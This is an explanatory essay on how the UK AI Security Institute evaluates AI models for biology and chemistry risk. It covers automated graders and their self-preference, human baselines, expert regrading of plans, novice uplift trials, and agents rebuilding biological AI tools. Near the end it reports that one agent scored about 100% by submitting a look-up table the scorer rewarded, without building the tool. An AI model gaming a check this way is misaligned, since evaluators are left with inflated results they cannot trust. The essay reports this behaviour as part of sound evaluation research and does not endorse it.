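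Using several graders from different developers helps. When Pombal and colleagues let five judges vote on the simple instructions, self-preference fell but did not disappear. Graders can also share a bias toward long or well-formatted answers, in which case they will agree and all be wrong. *VoirDire*, a grading method from November 2026, addresses this by changing an answer's style while trying to keep its quality the same, then measuring how the grades change. *VoirDire* also includes a theoretical argument that the grades alone can't be used to tell whether agreement comes from quality or from a shared bias. Agreement among automated graders therefore can't replace AISI's comparison with experts.

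### LLM judges on trial

AISI returned to the subject on 9 July 2025 with *LLM judges on trial*, a post about the method in *Skewed Score*. By then it was citing studies in which graders gave higher marks to models of their own family. Dubois and colleagues offer a statistical model that estimates such biases in the same analysis as the scores themselves. For each grade, it adds up several influences:

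φ = overall average + effect of the grader + effect of the model + effect of this grader with this model

The grader effect measures how lenient a grader is overall, and the model effect measures how good a model's answers are. If a grader gives one model higher marks than these two effects predict, the last term measures the difference, which may be self-preference.

Cutpoints divide the continuous scale of the sum φ into grades. AISI's three ordered grades would need two cutpoints, and the probability of a grade at or below cutpoint *c* is 1/(1 + e^(φ − *c*)). If the cutpoints are −1 and 1 and φ is 0, an answer has a 27% chance of a C. A self-preference effect of 1 would raise that to 50%. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when experts have graded only a few dozen answers.

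All the data in the paper are simulated. Dubois and colleagues follow an imaginary researcher who has 100 answers graded from 1 to 10. In one example, a human and two automated graders mark answers from two models, and each automated grader belongs to the same family as one of the models. The analysis finds signs that both automated graders are biased towards the model from their own family, though the ranges overlap and the paper calls for more data. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which presents the same framework, also uses simulated examples. Neither paper examines a real grader, so neither confirms or refutes what AISI reported in 2024.

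The simulations show that alpha alone doesn't distinguish a consistently strict grader from an erratic one. In one simulation, alpha was below zero, which suggests severe disagreement, but most of that disagreement came from humans consistently giving higher marks than the automated graders. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency, alpha rose substantially. The distinction matters because a team can correct for a grader that is always a little strict, while an erratic one is a bigger problem.

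### Choosing the people to compare with

A model's score of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score on the same questions. AISI can test experts or novices, with or without web search, and with plenty of time or very little. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest that experts with ample time and web access might represent the upper bound of human ability, while novices with little time are closer to an average user without AI. In tests AISI reported in May 2024, experts had web search and up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Web access now needs a careful definition because people may use AI while searching. In the sample text for McCaslin and colleagues' standard, experts may use the internet but not AI tools.

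AISI found it very helpful to agree on the details of the human comparison group beforehand with the people who would use the result. Suppose novices score 30%, specialists score 65% and the model scores 50%. An official worried about models giving novices new abilities may find this alarming, while one worried only about models that outdo specialists may not. If they choose the comparison after seeing the scores, each can pick the group that supports what they already thought. Agreeing beforehand also shows whether beating the group would be enough evidence for the officials, who may also want to know, for instance, whether expert-level instructions help people do a task in the real world.

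The label "expert" is too vague for such an agreement. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report each group's field, qualifications and recruitment, because someone with a doctorate in biology may know little about the particular risk. They also ask evaluators to report any differences between the human and AI versions of the test, such as people answering only some of the questions.

If the automated grader also scores the human answers, it must be fair to people as well as to models. Dubois and colleagues cite earlier research in which graders preferred machine-written text.

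### Paying them and deciding how many

To encourage people to try hard, AISI paid them a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one. But when a question looked too hard, some people entered a brief wrong answer and moved on. Suppose the base rate is £2, the bonus is £3, and a hard question takes half an hour with a one-in-ten chance of success. Someone can earn £2 in a minute by entering a useless answer, and working for the full half hour adds only 30p on average. The human baseline is then too low, probably most of all on the hardest questions, and the model looks more impressive than it should.

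This kind of bonus is common. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI, found that performance bonuses most often depend on accuracy, and quotes one study that paid £0.50 per correct answer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes a scheme meant to prevent rushing. Participants could not answer until enough time had passed to read the material at 238 words a minute, plus ten seconds. They gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and lost nothing for saying they were unsure. This scheme discourages blind guessing on short tasks, but on a question that needs half an hour of work, people could still wait out the timer and choose "unsure".

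In their sample text, McCaslin and colleagues describe experts who earn $200 an hour, with bonuses for total scores above 60%, 70% and 80%. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but needs a time limit, which they set at eight hours. To guard against experts exploiting the payment scheme, AISI works with people it has known for a long time and, before large experiments, asks colleagues how they would exploit it.

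To decide how many people to test, AISI suggests a power calculation, which gives the number needed to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a chosen size. The usual target is an 80% chance, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If people's scores have a standard deviation σ, and the evaluators treat the model's score as exact and want to detect a difference Δ, they need roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (σ/Δ)²

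With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 18 people are enough to detect a 10-point difference, but a 5-point difference takes about 71. Smaller groups are enough only when evaluators expect a large gap. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), a study of reasoning about other minds, the researchers calculated that one comparison needed only 13 participants per group because they expected a large effect, and they tested 172 people. Specialists in a narrow field are harder to find. The sample text from McCaslin and colleagues describes 15 experts who averaged 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%. A model that scored 70% on the same test would not clearly have beaten them.

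## What the scores showed and which other tests were needed

AISI published its first question-answer scores in May 2024, four months before Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explained the method. In *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, AISI (2024) reported how five models then in public use answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions. It identified the models by colour and divided the questions into basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology. Most of the models did about as well as experts with doctorates or relevant work experience. Green did slightly worse than the experts, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often than they did.

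This comparison was fairly rough. Two experts answered each basic biology question, three answered each question on chemistry and automation, and eleven divided the advanced biology questions among themselves. With so few people, one unusually good or bad expert could move the baseline. The automated grader was also imperfect. Less than 1% of the time, it marked a reply correct when humans had marked it incorrect, but it disagreed with them more about what counted as partially correct. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.52 between the grader and humans, compared with 0.8 between humans. The finding about Yellow depends on the partially correct grades, so it is probably the least secure. AISI improved the grader afterwards.

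The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers two private question sets, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. AISI cites the 2024 post for its method. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the experts' score in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry later that year. By the time of the report, the best model score in biology was about 60% above the experts'.

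That 60% is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the best model earned about 61% of the marks (1.6 × 38%), 23 percentage points more than the experts. On biology questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best model's score was almost 90% higher than that, at about 83%.

A relative score also depends on how well the experts did. A perfect model would beat them by 163% in biology and 108% in chemistry. AISI's experts had doctorates or were "equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. A person with that background may know little about laboratory technique, and their wrong answers would make the model's lead look larger.

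The other difficulty is saturation, when models score so high that a test leaves little room to distinguish them. A model that scores 83% can gain at most 17 points, and some of those may be impossible to earn if the grading guidance omits a valid answer. AISI had made the questions hard even for specialists, yet models went from matching the experts to scoring this high in under two years. Evaluators in other fields have the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the testing organisation METR that skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

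### What a question set leaves out

AISI knew the limits of question sets before models reached these scores. In May 2024, it described its chemistry and biology tests as focused on knowledge retrieval and announced longer planning tasks and trials with human participants. In September, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote that a full assessment would always combine QA evaluations with methods like these.

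*Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink), another AISI post from 2024, argues that short questions don't test whether a model can reason and plan its way through a complex experiment. An average over a field as broad as biology can also hide narrow strengths. If a set covers ten topics equally and a model scores 90% on one and 40% on each of the others, its average is 45%, which would badly mislead anyone worried about that one topic. AISI's results from May 2024 were similarly uneven. Purple beat the experts at proposing approaches to advanced biology problems, but models sometimes invented function names when writing code for laboratory robots.

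Pencharz and colleagues also object that experts make up the questions, so a user might never need the answers, or might have them and still be stuck. They would prefer questions taken from real conversations, which was also AISI's remedy for exam-like questions.

AISI's long-form task asks a model for a complete step-by-step plan to reach a practical goal. A good plan runs to more than 3,000 tokens, about ten times the length of a QA answer, and would take an expert several hours to write. AISI tests each model on its own, with web search, and with a collection of relevant papers chosen by experts. In some runs it also asks the model to revise its plan in response to either standard follow-up questions or criticism from a second copy of the model.

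An automated grader then scores the plan from 0 to 10 against an expert rubric. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and the grader works upwards until the plan fails a requirement. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and wouldn't work as written. AISI calls a plan feasible if it scores 5 or more, and higher scores mean a better chance of success. AISI grades each plan ten times and takes the median.

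The strict order of the levels can hide large differences between plans. Two plans may both score 2 because they omit the same component, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. AISI therefore also gives partial credit, with one to four points for each requirement a plan meets anywhere in the rubric.

### When experts reread the plans

Pencharz and colleagues published results for one harmless task, the genetic modification of a garden plant. The grader rated 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those from the next best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But experts regraded a small sample of the plans rated feasible and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them.

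The experts followed the rubric closely rather than their own opinions. Their scores were lower than the grader's, often because the rubric required a plan to name one component explicitly and the grader tended to accept a generic description. Because the score stops at the first failed requirement, reading one requirement leniently can raise a plan's score by several levels.

It is hard to say how many of the plans would have failed in practice. A plan whose score drops from 8 to 6 is still feasible. The missing name may also matter little to someone with the skill to carry out the work, and Pencharz and colleagues ask whether the rubric should require it at all. If experts agree that it shouldn't, AISI can delete the requirement and many of the plans may regain their marks. If they want to keep it, AISI can tell the grader that a generic description is wrong. The sample was also small.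 AISI routinely picks five feasible plans per task and has two experts grade them.

That routine can only catch plans the grader scored too high. A plan that uses a valid method missing from the rubric gets a low score, as happens with question sets, so it never reaches the experts. Pencharz and colleagues admit that this happens. They also admit that the grader can't check facts and sometimes credits plans with information they don't contain. They found that work on one rubric carried over poorly to the next task, so AISI could not add tasks without substantial new work.

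AISI later also tested the rubric by having people carry out selected plans in a laboratory. According to the Trends Report, models began to produce feasible plans in late 2024, and this laboratory work confirmed that some of them were feasible. This is better evidence than a second reading of the plans, but it covers only the selected ones.

### What people could do with the help

Even if a model can produce a sound plan, a beginner may not be able to get one from it or follow it. A human uplift study tests this by comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't. Pencharz and colleagues call such studies the gold standard, but say they are slow and expensive.

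In one AISI study, non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure. According to the AISI report, the odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. For example, if 10% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, the ratio would imply about 34% in the AI group, or about 67% if the internet group's rate had been 30%.

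*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could complete laboratory work instead. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without technical instruction from staff. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

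So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and almost every intermediate step was reached by more of its members. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

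The trial does provide evidence against very large effects. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, about 25% of the AI group would have completed the core tasks, or 3.8 times the rate in the internet group. That ratio is above the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. For these tasks and the models of mid-2025, AI probably helped people finish laboratory work less than it had helped AISI's participants write plans. However, an effect at the bottom of AISI's range, 2.8 times the odds, would fall just inside the interval.

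Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between test scores and results in the laboratory. Benchmark questions often use an expert's vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The models may also have been at fault. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the trial with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. They focused on a task that began with a choice participants could make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far had chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to succeed, so a lack of manual skill seemed to have stopped most of them.

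The original analysis counted a choice as correct if someone had requested the right items, even if they had also requested several wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 had reached the manual stage with choices that could work, so the success rate at that stage could be as high as 41%, instead of the 21% implied by the original count.

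The chat transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. This task was the only one of the five on which the AI group succeeded less often than the internet group, which fits their explanation.

The reanalysis can show where people went wrong, but not how many would have finished if they had been given better advice. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful or skilled in the laboratory, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for the rest. Only a new trial with current models would show how much difference the better advice makes.

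AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. That doesn't show that the model caused their success, since more determined people may both ask more questions and finish more work. Hong and colleagues had enough data to check for the same pattern on one task, where heavier use did not predict success.

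### Tests in which the model does the work

Uplift studies measure how much a model's advice helps people, but models can now do much of the computer work themselves. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by building or modifying specialised biological AI tools. Some developers of these tools keep their code private partly to prevent misuse, but that protection is weak if an agent can rebuild the tool from a published description.

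In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio tested whether AI agents could rebuild selected functions of three published tools (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*). They gave four agents training data, one graphics processor, 12 hours and either the abstract or the full paper, but no internet access. They scored each rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's and emphasised the best of three attempts, which a real imitator would keep.

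All four agents matched the simplest tool almost exactly, so that task was already saturated. On the second tool, which designs protein sequences, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper, while the other agents averaged between 77% and 92%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't treat scores above 100% as proof of a better tool, because the agents optimised for one measure, which the original developers had less reason to do.

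GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% on the most complex tool, but it did so by submitting a look-up table of known protein structures, which the scoring program rewarded, instead of building the tool. Claude Opus 5's best attempts scored about 60%, but their output was much less varied than the original tool's. No agent clearly reproduced this tool. The time limit may be part of the reason, since even the developers' own training code scored zero after 12 hours on the same hardware.

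Agent tasks thus have some of the same faults as question sets. The look-up table is a shortcut much like those in multiple-choice tests, and memorisation is also a problem. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of recalled details in 24 of the 72 attempts. Of those, 17 involved the protein-sequence tool, the oldest and most widely copied of the three. Muthupandiyan and colleagues could not determine how much this had helped the agents.

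### Tests that outsiders can't check

Readers could learn about the look-up table because Muthupandiyan and colleagues published every score, along with additional measurements that revealed it. AISI's question sets are private, so an outsider who sees that a model has beaten biology experts by 60% can't read the questions, judge whether the guidance is fair or regrade the answers. Such checks can change a result. When a second team with access to the notebooks reanalysed the laboratory trial, it changed the number of people who had chosen wrongly from 4 to 27.

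Keeping a test private helps keep its answers out of training data. A private set can also help detect memorisation in public tests. In its May 2024 cyber evaluations, AISI ran models on public hacking challenges and on ten private ones. The models did about equally well on both, which suggests that leaked solutions did not explain the public scores.

The second reason is that a good set of questions and model answers about a dangerous subject could help someone do harm, so AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks. It does share its findings directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments, according to its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). These groups can act on the results, but the companies have an interest in how their models appear, and the public still has to trust AISI's account.

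The case for secrecy is stronger for some questions than for others. AISI's 2024 set included basic biology questions whose answers are common in textbooks and online. Publishing them would hardly help an attacker, though it could still spoil them as a test. That matters much less once models have saturated them. AISI could then release the harmless questions with their guidance, the models' answers and the grades, so that others could check how well the method had worked, and keep the dangerous questions private. Even one public example is valuable. With the garden-plant task, AISI could explain exactly where its grader and its experts had disagreed.
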